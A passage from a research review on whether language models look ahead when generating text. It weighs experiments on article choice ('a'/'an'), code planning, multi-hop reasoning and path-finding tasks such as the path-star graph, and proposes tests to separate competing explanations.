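
Hanna and Ameisen described the noun in the prompt instead of including it. They built three sets of sentences in which a short grammatical word must agree with a later word.

| Task | Example | Items | How often the models produced the rarer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | "Someone who handles financial records is" → "an accountant" | 458 | "An": never at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, increasingly often at 4 and 8 billion, over 80% at 14 billion |
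| is/are | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" → "is 1" | 360 | "Is": mostly failed at 0.6 and 1.7 billion, just below chance at 4 billion, always correct from 8 billion |
| el/la | "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" → "el pulpo" (the octopus) | 411 | "La": more often with size, but never over 60% |

The percentages are recall, the share of sentences needing a given form in which the model predicted that form. All the models did well on "a" and "are", the more common forms, but a model that always wrote "a" would also do well on most of the first task. GPT-2 Large has a similar bias. In a sample of about 10 million tokens, "an" occurred 12,000 times but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times.

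The small Qwen-3 models can do the arithmetic, so their failures must have another cause. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog". This shows that they can work out the number once the verb is in place, but not that they had worked it out before. But when the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models were given "is" where "are" was right, they tended to write "1" to match it, which is backward constraint satisfaction.

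### Does "accountant" cause "an"?

In the 14-billion-parameter model's circuits, features for "accountant" at the word "is" activate other features that raise the score of "an". The "accountant" features seem to be the ordinary ones for that word, not special ones for planning. To test such features across the whole dataset, Hanna and Ameisen selected them automatically. A feature qualified if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either raised the score of the expected noun or had that noun in at least five of its ten most activating texts.

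They then set these features to zero in sentences that a model had completed correctly, and to five times their normal strength in sentences it had got wrong. Removing the features made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had far fewer of the relevant features active when they failed than when they succeeded, so they seem to fail partly because they don't represent the noun strongly enough in time.

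Neither edit had much effect where the right article was "a". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the features matter mainly when a model has to overcome its preference for the more common form. That seems right, but removing the features could have had little effect on "a" in any case. A model that writes "a" by default will still write it after losing its features for "bookkeeper", whether or not it had represented the noun. The evidence for lookahead therefore covers only "an", which leaves out most of the articles a model writes.

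There is good evidence that models look ahead when choosing "an". A representation of a particular later noun affects the choice of article, and the article it favours then makes that noun more likely.

In the Spanish task, by contrast, the researchers found few features for the coming noun, and editing them had little effect. They suspect this is because Qwen-3 isn't good enough at Spanish.

### A direct push on the article

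One rival explanation is that the vector for "accountant" happens to resemble the vector for "an". The feature would then raise the score of "an" directly, and the model would need only a general tendency to write some article there.

To test this, Hanna and Ameisen edited the "accountant" features again while holding all the model's other features fixed. The edits then had much weaker effects, and boosting the features hurt as often as it helped. So in English, most of the influence passes through later features, such as those that favour "an", rather than acting directly.

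Direct effects explain more in Chinese, where nouns take measure words, somewhat like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Swapping one noun's features for another's in ten Chinese sentences produced the other noun's measure word up to 52% of the time, and direct effects alone were about half as large. Hanna and Ameisen think some measure words are close enough in meaning to their nouns for the nouns' features to promote them directly.

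A direct push would also count as lookahead under this report's definition, because a representation of the later noun would still affect the article. Ruling out a direct push shows that the model has a separate step between the noun and the article the noun needs.

In a further experiment, the researchers boosted the same features in children's stories. The models often went on to write the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This is more evidence against the idea that the features directly promote the article. It also suggests that the features help the model choose between "a" and "an" where the sentence already calls for an article, but don't generally make it build a phrase around the noun.

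### "An accountant" as one long word

The other rival explanation, that a model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, is harder to exclude. Hanna and Ameisen reasonably reply that "is 1" is an implausible unit. But that example comes from a different task, and a model could treat phrases like "an accountant" as units without treating "is 1" as one.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, tested the articles themselves. They adapted a classic experiment in which people form the plurals of invented words such as "wug". First they looked at the vectors that models use for words as input, and found a single direction $d$ that separates words that take "an" from words that take "a". It classified nearly all the exceptions to the spelling rule correctly, such as "hour" and "university", although they had trained it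 only on regular words. They then made 500 artificial words by sampling random vectors with similar statistics to real ones, removing whatever lay along $d$, and adding back a chosen amount:

$$z(\alpha)=\tilde z+\alpha d$$

They put each artificial word into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ___" and had the model translate it. As $\alpha$ increased, three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters switched from "a" to "an". The models had never encountered these words, so they can't have stored them together with an article. Models therefore don't need ready-made units to choose the right article.

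This is the best evidence against the single-unit explanation, although it doesn't rule out units for familiar phrases. The artificial word was already in the Chinese sentence, so this isn't evidence of lookahead.

### Can a model's forecast of the noun change the article?

Kim and Lee also studied ordinary English text, where the noun comes later. Using a version of the *Future Lens* method, they trained a linear map $W_\ell$ to predict the final activation one token later, from which the model predicts the noun, using the activation just before the article. In late layers, the map's top five predictions included the word after the article about 90% of the time. In Llama-3.3-70B the figure was 82%, compared with 45% for randomly chosen positions. These are favourable cases, since Kim and Lee kept only sentences where the model had correctly predicted both the article and the word after it.

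To see whether this forecast affects the article, they ran the map backwards to find the direction before the article that corresponds to $d$:

$$s_\ell=\frac{W_\ell^\top d}{\lVert W_\ell^\top d\rVert}$$

Moving the activation along $s_\ell$ to the average value for the other article flipped 84% to 90% of choices in the three smaller models and 86% in Llama-3.3-70B. Similar edits flipped 75% of choices between "le" or "la" and "l'" in a French model, and 66% of choices between "un" and "uno" in an Italian one.

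Kim and Lee conclude that the models forecast the noun and use its sound to choose the article, but the same flips could have a simpler explanation. By the last layers, the activation also represents the article that the model is about to write, and "an" strongly suggests that the next word starts with a vowel. The map may have learned to use that clue. In that case, running it backwards would largely recover the direction for "an", and pushing the activation along that direction would change the article regardless of what the model had predicted about the noun.

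The depth at which steering works fits this suspicion. In the French and Italian models, the map predicts the coming noun accurately from the middle layers, but steering works well only in the last few. A model that looks up the noun's sound very late would show the same pattern, so the result is compatible with lookahead but is not strong evidence for it. Removing features for a particular noun, as Hanna and Ameisen did, is a more specific test.

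### Changing the answer to a question

*What's the plan?* extends the article test to question answering in the same 23 models it tested on rhyme. The researchers paired nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart" or "elephant" and "whale". They wrote questions that strongly suggest each noun, and neutral questions that either noun in a pair could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" They then steered the model from one noun to the other, as they had between rhymes, at a single position near the end of the question.

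Steering towards "heart" made "heart" and "a" more common in the answers and "an" less common. The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. The question mark was the best place to steer Llama and Qwen models on neutral questions, but the last word of the question worked better in most cases. On the suggestive questions, steering restored only a fraction of the target noun's normal frequency, so one position evidently doesn't control the whole answer.

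The researchers count the change of article as backward planning. But as in their rhyme experiments, the edit may just be like typing a different question. If so, the article would change no matter how the model normally chooses articles.

A smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B tries to rule this out with questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", followed by "Now there". The answer was always 1 or 3. Steering at the question mark had these effects:

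| Original answer | Verb switched | Number switched |
|---|---|---|
| "is 1" | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| "are 3" | 9.4% | 9.0% |

In the first row, the verb often changed to "are" but the number never became 3, so the steering can't have worked by replacing the planned number. The second row is more promising. On the question about keys, steering produced "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time, whereas typing "is" after "Now there" never led to "1". The vector must therefore have influenced the number in some way other than through the verb. But this example is only suggestive, because the researchers had just ten test questions for each answer, if they split the data evenly, and this one question could account for nearly all the switched verbs in that row.

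### Sorting a list of tuples

Code can require preparation over longer distances because an early choice of function or bracket limits what can follow. Nainani and colleagues applied their two tests for planning to MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems with automatic checks. They used the first 60 problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B solved.

In one problem, the model had to sort pairs such as `('English', 88)` by their second value. It wrote `return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. The `key` argument makes Python sort by the second value, which is numbered 1 because Python counts from zero. Without it, Python would sort by the subject's name.

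Testing every feature at every layer and position would mean tens of millions of experiments for a text of 100 tokens, so the procedure narrows the search:

1. It finds a set of features that can largely reproduce the model's prediction of the comma after `sorted(marks`. Such a set usually contains 20,000 to 30,000 features.
2. It keeps those that favour a token the model will write later. Here, one group favours "1", which comes eight tokens after the comma.
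3. It subtracts the whole group from the activations and lets the model continue. The model now writes a closing bracket instead of the comma, and "1" never appears.
4. It works back to the earliest feature with this effect, which is in layer 0 at the word "sorted".

The example passes both tests. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model writes the comma because it is planning to write "1".

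There are reasons to doubt this. Closing the bracket completes the function, so changing that single token also removes the words in between and the "1". Any edit that made the model close the bracket would therefore have passed. The feature may also represent the prompt's instruction to use the "second value", and favour "1" because Python numbers the second element 1. It would also be surprising to find a plan at layer 0, where the model has done little more than process the current word. Comparing the edit with random vectors of the same length would help to show whether the result depends on "1" at all.

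Another example involves looking less far ahead but is more convincing. Asked to form the largest possible number from some digits, the model began with `digits.sort()`. When the researchers suppressed features for "sort" before the model wrote `digits`, it began with `max_num = 0` instead and wrote a loop that looked for the largest digit. The new program was wrong but coherent, and the edit changed the method, not just cut the program short.

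### Planning, improvisation and undecided cases

The procedure labelled 13 of the 60 problems as planning and 11 as improvisation. It left the other 36 unclassified, so it can't show how common planning is in code. Labels can also differ within one program. In the problem about digits, the model seemed to plan for "sort", but a test at a later token was inconclusive.

The two kinds of case that Nainani and colleagues excluded show much of why planning is hard to identify. In one problem, features favoured "for", but the prompt already contained a loop. In other cases, the edit wrecked the output. Suppressing "-" in the digits problem produced a long run of quotation marks, and suppressing an opening bracket in another problem produced an endless stream of "the". Nainani and colleagues were right not to count these cases as planning, but the edits could have done milder damage of the same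 kind in the cases they did count.

One of the study's main examples may belong with the undecided cases. According to the main text, suppressing a planned "2" in a problem about tetrahedral numbers made the model abandon the correct formula, `(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`. But the appendix lists the suppressed token as "1", which the model had already written twice in the same function. Unless the "1" is a misprint, the study's own rule would exclude this example.

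Nainani and colleagues also ran the base version of Gemma-2-2B, before instruction tuning, on the 24 classified problems. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. The procedure still found signs of planning in the base model, sometimes for the wrong token. On the tetrahedral problem, features for "-" competed with those for "2", and the model produced the correct formula when the "-" features were suppressed. They conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it.

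The difference in scores is too large to confidently attribute to chance, but the planning problems may be harder. The instruction-tuned model's perfect score doesn't help settle this, because the researchers selected problems it could solve. The Qwen-3 results do support the broader conclusion. The base models were slightly better than the instruction-tuned ones at choosing "an", so they must have learned to do this from ordinary text.

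### From one token to a whole line

Choosing "an" to fit "accountant" requires much less than writing a line to end in "rabbit". The model represents "accountant" at the same position where it picks the article, so it doesn't have to store the noun for later positions. After writing "an", it can work out the noun again from the description and the article. The experiments with "a" and "an" therefore show that a model can use a later word to choose an earlier one, but not that it can keep a plan in place while it writes several other words.

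A mechanism that works over one token may not work over eight. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model plans ahead when choosing between "a" and "an" but showed little backward planning in couplets, and Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan separately for each kind of task. *What's the plan?* likewise found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions.

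Grammar rarely requires a model to look far ahead, so a short horizon in grammar doesn't show that the model can't look further. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small transformers that also had a much shorter horizon on an artificial grammar than on finding a path.

Training may also put little pressure on language models to prepare for later words. During ordinary training, the network receives the correct text up to each token, even where it would have written something else. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it loses some accuracy on that one token and then receives "an" anyway. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that there may be more pressure to plan when models are trained by reinforcement learning on their own output, where a badly chosen word stays in the text.

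## Is multi-hop reasoning a form of lookahead?

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model has to combine the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. Researchers call this multi-hop reasoning, and they call Texas, the unstated intermediate answer, the bridge entity. Finding the bridge entity in a model's activations isn't evidence that the model represents any token beyond the next one. A model that gets to Austin by way of Texas does resemble one that looks ahead, because it represents something that isn't in the prompt, but it uses Texas to work out the next token and never writes it.

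However, Zahedi and colleagues found that Gemma-3-4B works out the capital at the word "Dallas", when "Austin" is still a later token. This is at most forward planning, because the word "is" between them doesn't depend on the capital.

Path-finding is more relevant to lookahead. A network that has to write a route to a goal may need to work out later steps before it can choose the first one, and it can do this with much the same computation that infers Austin from "the capital of the state containing Dallas".

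### Does the model really go through Texas?

Dallas and Austin often appear together in text, so a model might have learned to connect them directly. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found both a path from Dallas to Austin through features for Texas and a direct path. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and Claude named other state capitals instead of Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a question about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento", which a direct link between Dallas and Austin can't explain. Some replacements, all using places that aren't US states, needed a stronger intervention.

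Swaps like this can mislead if the inserted activation already contains the other answer. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by moving activations between different kinds of question. Gemma-2-27B had to continue lists such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the answer is Ottawa because Oshawa is in Canada. Other lists paired universities with their country's telephone code.

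The researchers copied the output of two attention heads in layer 24 from a telephone-code list into a capital-city list. The capital of the telephone-code list's country then became Gemma's top answer more than 40% of the time and reached the top ten at least 73% of the time. Without the edit, that capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. If the heads carried the finished answer, the edit should have favoured a telephone code, so they evidently carry the country, and later layers convert it into the kind of answer the list requires. The 2-billion-parameter model in the same family has only a weak and noisy version of this mechanism.

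### Three and four hops

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) invented all the facts to rule out shortcuts from ordinary text. They trained networks with the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch on profiles of 500 people, with sentences like "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". They also trained the networks on questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", then tested them on combinations that hadn't appeared in training.

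The networks learned to answer questions with up to four hops, but each extra hop took far more training data. They mastered two hops with 20,000 questions and three with 200,000. Accuracy on four hops was 6.3% after training on one million questions and 100% after two million. Most of this increase comes from the number of possible combinations of relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops.

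Probes could read all the intermediate people at the last token of the question. To test whether the network used them, Yao and colleagues replaced the activation there with one from a question that differed in a single intermediate person. Changing the first person had the most effect in layer 1, the second mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later people in deeper layers. This is very good evidence that the network looks up one person after another in successive layers.

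Yao and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of relations, a network whose attention patterns don't depend on the person named needs at least

$$L\ge\frac{k}{8pdH}$$

layers to answer questions with $k$ hops, where $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $d$ the width and $H$ the number of attention heads. They present this as support for the idea that depth must grow with the number of hops. But for a network as wide as theirs at 16-bit precision, the formula doesn't require even a second layer until a question has more than about a million hops. The patching results are much better evidence about four.

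### When the answer appears before the bridge

If a model looks up one fact after another, the bridge entities should become readable in order, with the final answer last. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using questions about real facts in two ordinary language models. They used only questions where the model correctly gave the full answer and every separate fact.

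To read an activation, they copied it into a prompt made of short descriptions, such as "Syria is a country in the Middle East", followed by a placeholder. The model then described whatever the activation represented. This method needs no trained probe. The table gives the average earliest layer at which the model named each entity.

| Model | Hops | First bridge entity, read at the question's subject | Final answer, read at the last token |
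|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

When Llama answers four-hop questions, the answer becomes readable in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. Information can't flow from a later layer to an earlier one, so if the model first represents the bridge in layer 5 or 6, an answer already present in layer 4 can't have come from it.

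Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once, including likely answers, and that attention in deeper layers picks out the relevant ones. On this account, working through the hops in order is only the most common way models answer two-hop questions. They compare the early answer to an intuition, which can influence the final choice without a chain of reasoning. That seems plausible, since the wording of a question can narrow down the answer before the model has recalled any facts. For example, the words "What is the capital of the country where..." already make a few dozen well-known cities more likely.

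The evidence for a reversal is limited, though. The reversal appears in the averages only for Llama at four hops, although it becomes more common in individual questions as the number of hops grows. Descriptions generated from early layers are noisy and may match the right entity by chance, but filtering out suspicious ones didn't remove the effect in Llama.

A bigger problem is that the results of the interventions don't match the readings. When Liu and colleagues disrupted early activations at the last few tokens, the effect was large in GPT-J, where the averages show no reversal, and much smaller in Llama, where they do show one. So the early answer in Llama may have little influence on what the model writes. The result gives good reason to doubt that every multi-hop answer comes from a strict sequence of lookups, but it doesn't overturn the sequence that Yao and colleagues found in their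 own networks.

Neither order would show lookahead, because at the last token of the question, the final answer is the next token, whichever layer it first appears in.

The order in which models work out the facts may help explain why they fail on questions even when they know all the facts. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) describes a 2024 finding that models work out the bridge early but start on the second fact much later, sometimes too late to finish. It also reports that strengthening certain attention heads that pass the bridge on can recover the right answer without training. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly attributes these failures to a mismatch between the layers that represent the bridge and the layers that reason with it. A network that works out a path one step per layer can also run out of layers before it finishes.

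### Climbing a tree from the goal

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes the backward-chaining network mentioned earlier. The network has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. Each prompt lists the connections of a random 16-node tree in shuffled order, then names a goal at the end of one branch, followed by the root. The network has to write the path from the root to the goal. It wrote the correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 trees that were not in its training data.

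Nothing about the first node shows that it leads to the goal, so the network works back from the goal, one connection per layer. The first layer copies the goal to the last position, where the network then looks up each connection. In the earlier example of a path from A through B and D to G, it finds D and then B.

To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of one layer's attention head with its output on a different tree. The two trees had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal but differed in almost every other way, which made the test demanding. If the head only supplies that node, the replacement should make no difference. Performance stayed close to 100% for paths of up to five connections, the longest that six layers can trace up the tree this way.

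For longer paths, the network builds partial paths from other nodes and stores them at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas. Disrupting those positions had almost no effect on paths of up to five connections but a large effect on longer ones. As a fallback, the last two layers favour children of the current node that have children of their own, since a dead end is usually wrong.

This is nearly the same computation as Yao and colleagues found. B is the parent of G's parent, just as the answer to a two-hop question might be the teacher of Jennifer's instructor. In both networks, each layer looks up one relation and passes the result on. But Jennifer's instructor never appears in the answer, whereas G's parent, D, is a token that the network will write after B. The network therefore represents a later token and uses it to choose an earlier one.

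As in Sokoban, the network finds the right first move by applying constraints backwards from the goal. In a simpler task, trained networks often choose their first move without using the goal.

### The path-star task

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed what they consider a minimal test of lookahead. The prompt describes a graph with several separate arms leading out from a central node, and names the end of one arm as the goal. The network has to list the nodes of that arm from the centre outwards. The only difficult choice is the first node after the centre, because from there only one path leads outwards.

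In principle, the network could easily choose the right arm by starting from the goal and following the only path back to the centre. Yet networks trained in the usual way chose an arm at random. On graphs with $d$ arms, they got about $1/d$ of the paths right, even when the graphs had the same shape and size as those in training. This happened with small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a different architecture.

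Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the standard practice of giving the network the correct earlier tokens during training, which researchers call teacher forcing. If $g$ is the prompt and $r_1,\dots,r_l$ are the nodes after the centre, training minimises

$$-\log p(r_1\mid g)-\sum_{i=2}^{l}\log p(r_i\mid g,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

Every term in the sum after the first has an easy solution. To predict $r_3$, for example, the network only has to find the connection that starts at $r_2$, which it has just received. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once the network has learned the cheat, only the first term can still train it to look ahead.

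That term provides little training signal because it rewards the network only when the whole chain of lookups is right. If four lookups are correct and one is wrong, the network ends up at an arbitrary node and does no better than chance. With ten possible operations at each of five steps, it would have to search 100,000 combinations without any indication that it was getting closer. This argument is informal and assumes that partial solutions get no reward, but it explains why more examples don't help.

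The path-star task also shows a limit to pre-caching. Training rewards storing information early only if later positions need it, and in this task they don't, because the correct previous node is always in the context.

Bachmann and Nagarajan checked the explanation in several ways:

- They gave trained networks a randomly chosen first node. The networks almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.
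- They trained networks to write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre. This removes the difficult choice, and even small networks learned the task.
- They replaced the correct earlier nodes with a meaningless token during training, which makes the cheat impossible. Most networks then failed to learn at all, but on some easier graphs they solved the task, and they learned the nodes nearest the goal first.

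The networks that fail write paths in which every step follows a real connection, but the paths end in the wrong place. The steps are only locally compatible, so next-token training doesn't guarantee lookahead even when a task requires it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same problem affects story-writing, where an author may have to invent a backstory before inventing the conflict, even though the conflict comes first on the page. They don't test this, and I doubt that the comparison is close. In the path-star task, a partly correct plan doesn't help. But a network that anticipates only the rhyme sound or general topic of a couplet predicts the next words a little better, so training can reward partial lookahead.

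### Why some networks learn it anyway

Brinkmann and colleagues also used teacher forcing, and their network succeeded. The shape of the graph seems to explain much of the difference. In a tree, the path can branch again after the first step, so the previous node doesn't determine the next one. Choices near the goal need only one or two lookups, and the network can then extend this process to longer paths.

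*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two shapes. On star graphs with two arms of five nodes, networks trained to predict the next token stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they received. On trees that branch at every step, networks trained the same way began to succeed, and accuracy rose with more data and larger networks.

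Huang and colleagues also trained networks to predict several future tokens at once, using a separate output for each. Predicting one extra token was enough for 100% accuracy on the star graphs after 500,000 examples, although the network still wrote one token at a time when they tested it. They show in a simplified two-layer network that this helps because the extra output reads directly from the first layer and trains it to attend to the end node. The second layer then only has to find the node before the end node.

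The benefit varies a lot between tasks. With seven predicted tokens instead of one, accuracy on 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, rose from 10.4% to 87.5%. On Countdown, where the network combines numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

Networks that don't have to learn from left to right can also solve the path-star task. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports reliable success with training that predicts hidden tokens in any order. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), networks that fill in text in any order solved graphs with five arms in some runs, when they happened to discover the reverse order. Autoregressive networks stayed at chance, about 20%.

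An autoregressive network doesn't necessarily need a new kind of training to look ahead. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, kept standard next-token prediction and made the task learnable through small changes to it. One change was to hide or replace some of the correct earlier nodes during training, which worked because the network then had to perform longer chains of lookups. Listing each arm's connections in order, mixed in with those of other arms, also worked. This second change leaves the cheat available, so the cheat can't be the only obstacle to learning the task.

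Frydenlund rightly concludes that the general claim that next-token training can't produce planning is unfounded, or at least extremely limited. But the original failure is real, and Frydenlund reproduced it on graphs with only nine nodes. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes it as a failure of optimisation, since a transformer can represent the solution but ordinary training doesn't find it.

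Training on easier problems seems to be the most general remedy. When Yao and colleagues introduced two-hop questions first, then three-hop and finally four-hop ones, their networks needed only a twentieth as many four-hop questions. Mixing all three from the start helped much less.

### Learning to search larger graphs

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers to choose the next step towards a goal in more varied graphs. They measured difficulty by how many steps the network has to look ahead to tell the right path from the wrong ones. Most random graphs require only one or two steps of lookahead. A network trained on such graphs was right 93% of the time when it had to look four steps ahead, but only 26% of the time at five.

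Another network was trained on graphs built so that simple rules of thumb wouldn't work, with every distance up to 20 equally common. It was right at least 96% of the time at every distance. When the training graphs only went up to a distance of 12, the network still handled a distance of 14, but its accuracy fell to 67% at 16. So the method it learned works only slightly beyond the distances it was trained on.

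This method is faster than climbing one step per layer. The network keeps a set of reachable nodes for every node in the graph and merges these sets in each layer. In an idealised version, if $R_n(v)$ is the set for node $v$ after $n$ layers, then

$$R_{n+1}(v)=\bigcup_{u\in R_n(v)}R_n(u)$$

If one layer has found which nodes are up to four steps from each node, the next can combine those results to find which are up to eight steps away. The distance doubles with each layer, so six layers could cover about 32 steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves a similar result for networks that write out their search move by move: each extra layer doubles how far they can check before a move. That construction is exact, whereas trained language models seem to search more approximately.

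In the networks that Saparov and colleagues analysed, every position can read every other, so they aren't autoregressive in the usual sense. This makes merging easier, since a connection can use others that appear later in the list. The task also became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and making the networks larger didn't solve the problem. Writing out intermediate steps made the task easier, but larger graphs remained difficult.

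Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested much larger language models on star graphs. They asked only for the first node and trained each model on a single arm length, so it couldn't build up from easier cases. A small transformer trained from scratch learned to handle three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B handled five. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, handled seven with only a few examples in its prompt and written reasoning switched off. These figures are generous in that a model only had to do detectably better than chance. Newer models may handle more steps.

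These results help reconcile the earlier studies. Bachmann and Nagarajan also used a single arm length at a time, and their models failed completely, while Saparov and colleagues mixed distances, and their models succeeded at a distance of 20. Xu and colleagues found that models trained on five steps could do better than chance on up to eight, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight learned nothing. The larger models' main difficulty is therefore discovering the method, not carrying it out. Models that Xu and colleagues taught to write out the path back from the goal solved graphs with 20 steps after just 20 training updates.

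The mistakes also suggest that the models work backward from the goal. When Qwen2.5-7B failed on longer arms, 95% of its wrong answers were nodes further along the correct arm, apparently because it ran out of steps before it reached the centre. The path-finding networks that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained may also work backward.

### Which of these tasks test lookahead?

A multi-hop task tests lookahead if its intermediate results are future tokens or states and an earlier choice depends on them.

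| Task | Intermediate results | Does the network write them later? | Does an earlier choice depend on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing Dallas | Texas | No | No |
| Four-hop questions about invented people | Three other people | No | No |
| Writing a whole path through a tree | Later nodes on the path | Yes | Yes |
| Naming only the first node of an arm | Other nodes on the arm | No | Yes, if they count as future states |

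Answering a factual question fails this test no matter how many hops it takes, but writing a path passes if the network works the path out, as Brinkmann and colleagues' network does, rather than just picking an arm.

Naming only the first node is harder to classify. The other nodes are future states for anyone who follows the path, but the model never follows it. One could reword the problem as "which node comes four places before the goal?", which is an ordinary multi-hop question with the same answer. So the results from Xu and colleagues are best read as measuring how many lookups in a row a model can complete before it writes a token. That number limits how far ahead the model could plan this way, but it doesn't show how often the model plans.

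An ordinary sentence could involve both multi-hop reasoning and lookahead. For example, "The animal that symbolises Ronald Reagan's party is" continues with "an elephant". The Republican Party is the bridge entity between Reagan and the elephant, and the choice of "an" depends on the later token "elephant". If a model completes the sentence by looking ahead, replacing its representation of the Republican Party with one of the Democratic Party should make it write "a" instead of "an", because the Democratic symbol is a donkey.

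## Which experiments can separate the two explanations?

Imagine three programs that all complete the carrot couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

- **The storing program** picks "rabbit" at the line break and stores it there. Every later position fetches "rabbit" and chooses a word that leads towards it.
- **The recomputing program** works out the likeliest ending afresh at every position, from the first line and the words so far. It uses that ending to choose one word, and later positions ignore the result.
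- **The rereading program** fetches only the sound of "grab it". It has learned which words tend to occur in lines that end with this sound, and it favours them throughout the line, but it doesn't pick "rabbit" until it reaches the last word.

The storing and recomputing programs look ahead. The rereading program uses backward constraint satisfaction, and it is hard to distinguish from the other two. A simpler version that ignored the sound until the last word would be easier to detect.

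| Experiment | Storing | Recomputing | Rereading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the output | A rhyming line | A rhyming line | A rhyming line |
| Probe the line break for "rabbit" | Succeeds | Succeeds | Partly succeeds, from sound and topic |
| Steer the rhyme word to a new sound | New rhyme | New rhyme | New rhyme |
| Patch the line break from a couplet with another rhyme | New rhyme | Old rhyme | Old rhyme |
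| Block attention from the second line to the rhyme word | Still rhymes | Stops rhyming | Stops rhyming |
| Exchange "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break | The line leads to "habit" | At most the first word changes | No change |
| Exchange them at every position before the last | The line leads to "habit" | The line leads to "habit" | No change |
| Regenerate the ending from the middle words alone | Often rhymes | Often rhymes | Often rhymes |

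### What each experiment can tell apart

Reading more output doesn't help distinguish the three programs, because each line can have the same probability under all of them. Steering the rhyme word doesn't help either, because all three get the rhyme sound from "grab it".

A probe can't separate storing from recomputing, because both programs represent "rabbit" at the line break and differ only in whether later positions read it. The probe may also succeed on the rereading program, by learning that a carrot and "grab it" usually go with "rabbit". To rule this out, researchers have to test the probe on different first lines that share a rhyme and a topic. Sampling many second lines for the same first line won't help, because the activations at the line break are the same for all of them.

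Patching the line break and blocking attention to the rhyme word both distinguish the storing program from the recomputing and rereading programs. But neither experiment settles whether a network looks ahead, because the recomputing program looks ahead and gives the same result as the rereading program. A positive result is also ambiguous, because a variant of the rereading program could copy the sound to the line break and retrieve it from there. Like the storing program, it would switch to the new rhyme after patching and keep rhyming when attention to "grab it" was blocked. The heads that Ma and Rui found in Gemma-3-27B may do this kind of copying.

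Swapping two words that rhyme with each other avoids the problem, because the required sound stays the same. The swap has to cover every position before the last, or it will miss the recomputing program. It has to exclude the last position, because even the rereading program represents a particular word there.

*What's the plan?* reports the closest published experiment, which steered models between "night" and "light". The researchers started with 20 couplets for each word and kept only first lines that led to the intended word at least 80% of the time, which left a handful. They tested the steering on a single line about a forest path. They edited only the line break, so they couldn't have detected a plan that the model recomputes. They also reported only how often each word ended the line, not whether the words before it changed.

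Regenerating the ending from the middle words would identify the simple rereading program, whose middle words don't depend on the rhyme sound, but not the more capable one. The fact that "starving" suits "rabbit" better than it suits "habit" doesn't separate the two explanations either. The finished line is the same whether a lookahead program chose "starving" to suit "rabbit" or the rereading program chose "rabbit" to suit "starving".

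Regeneration becomes much more useful after an exchange. Let $m$ be the middle words that a program normally writes and $m'$ the middle words it writes after the exchange. With the first line and the edit both removed, we can measure how much more $m'$ favours "habit":

$$\Delta=\log\frac{p(\text{habit}\mid m')}{p(\text{rabbit}\mid m')}-\log\frac{p(\text{habit}\mid m)}{p(\text{rabbit}\mid m)}$$

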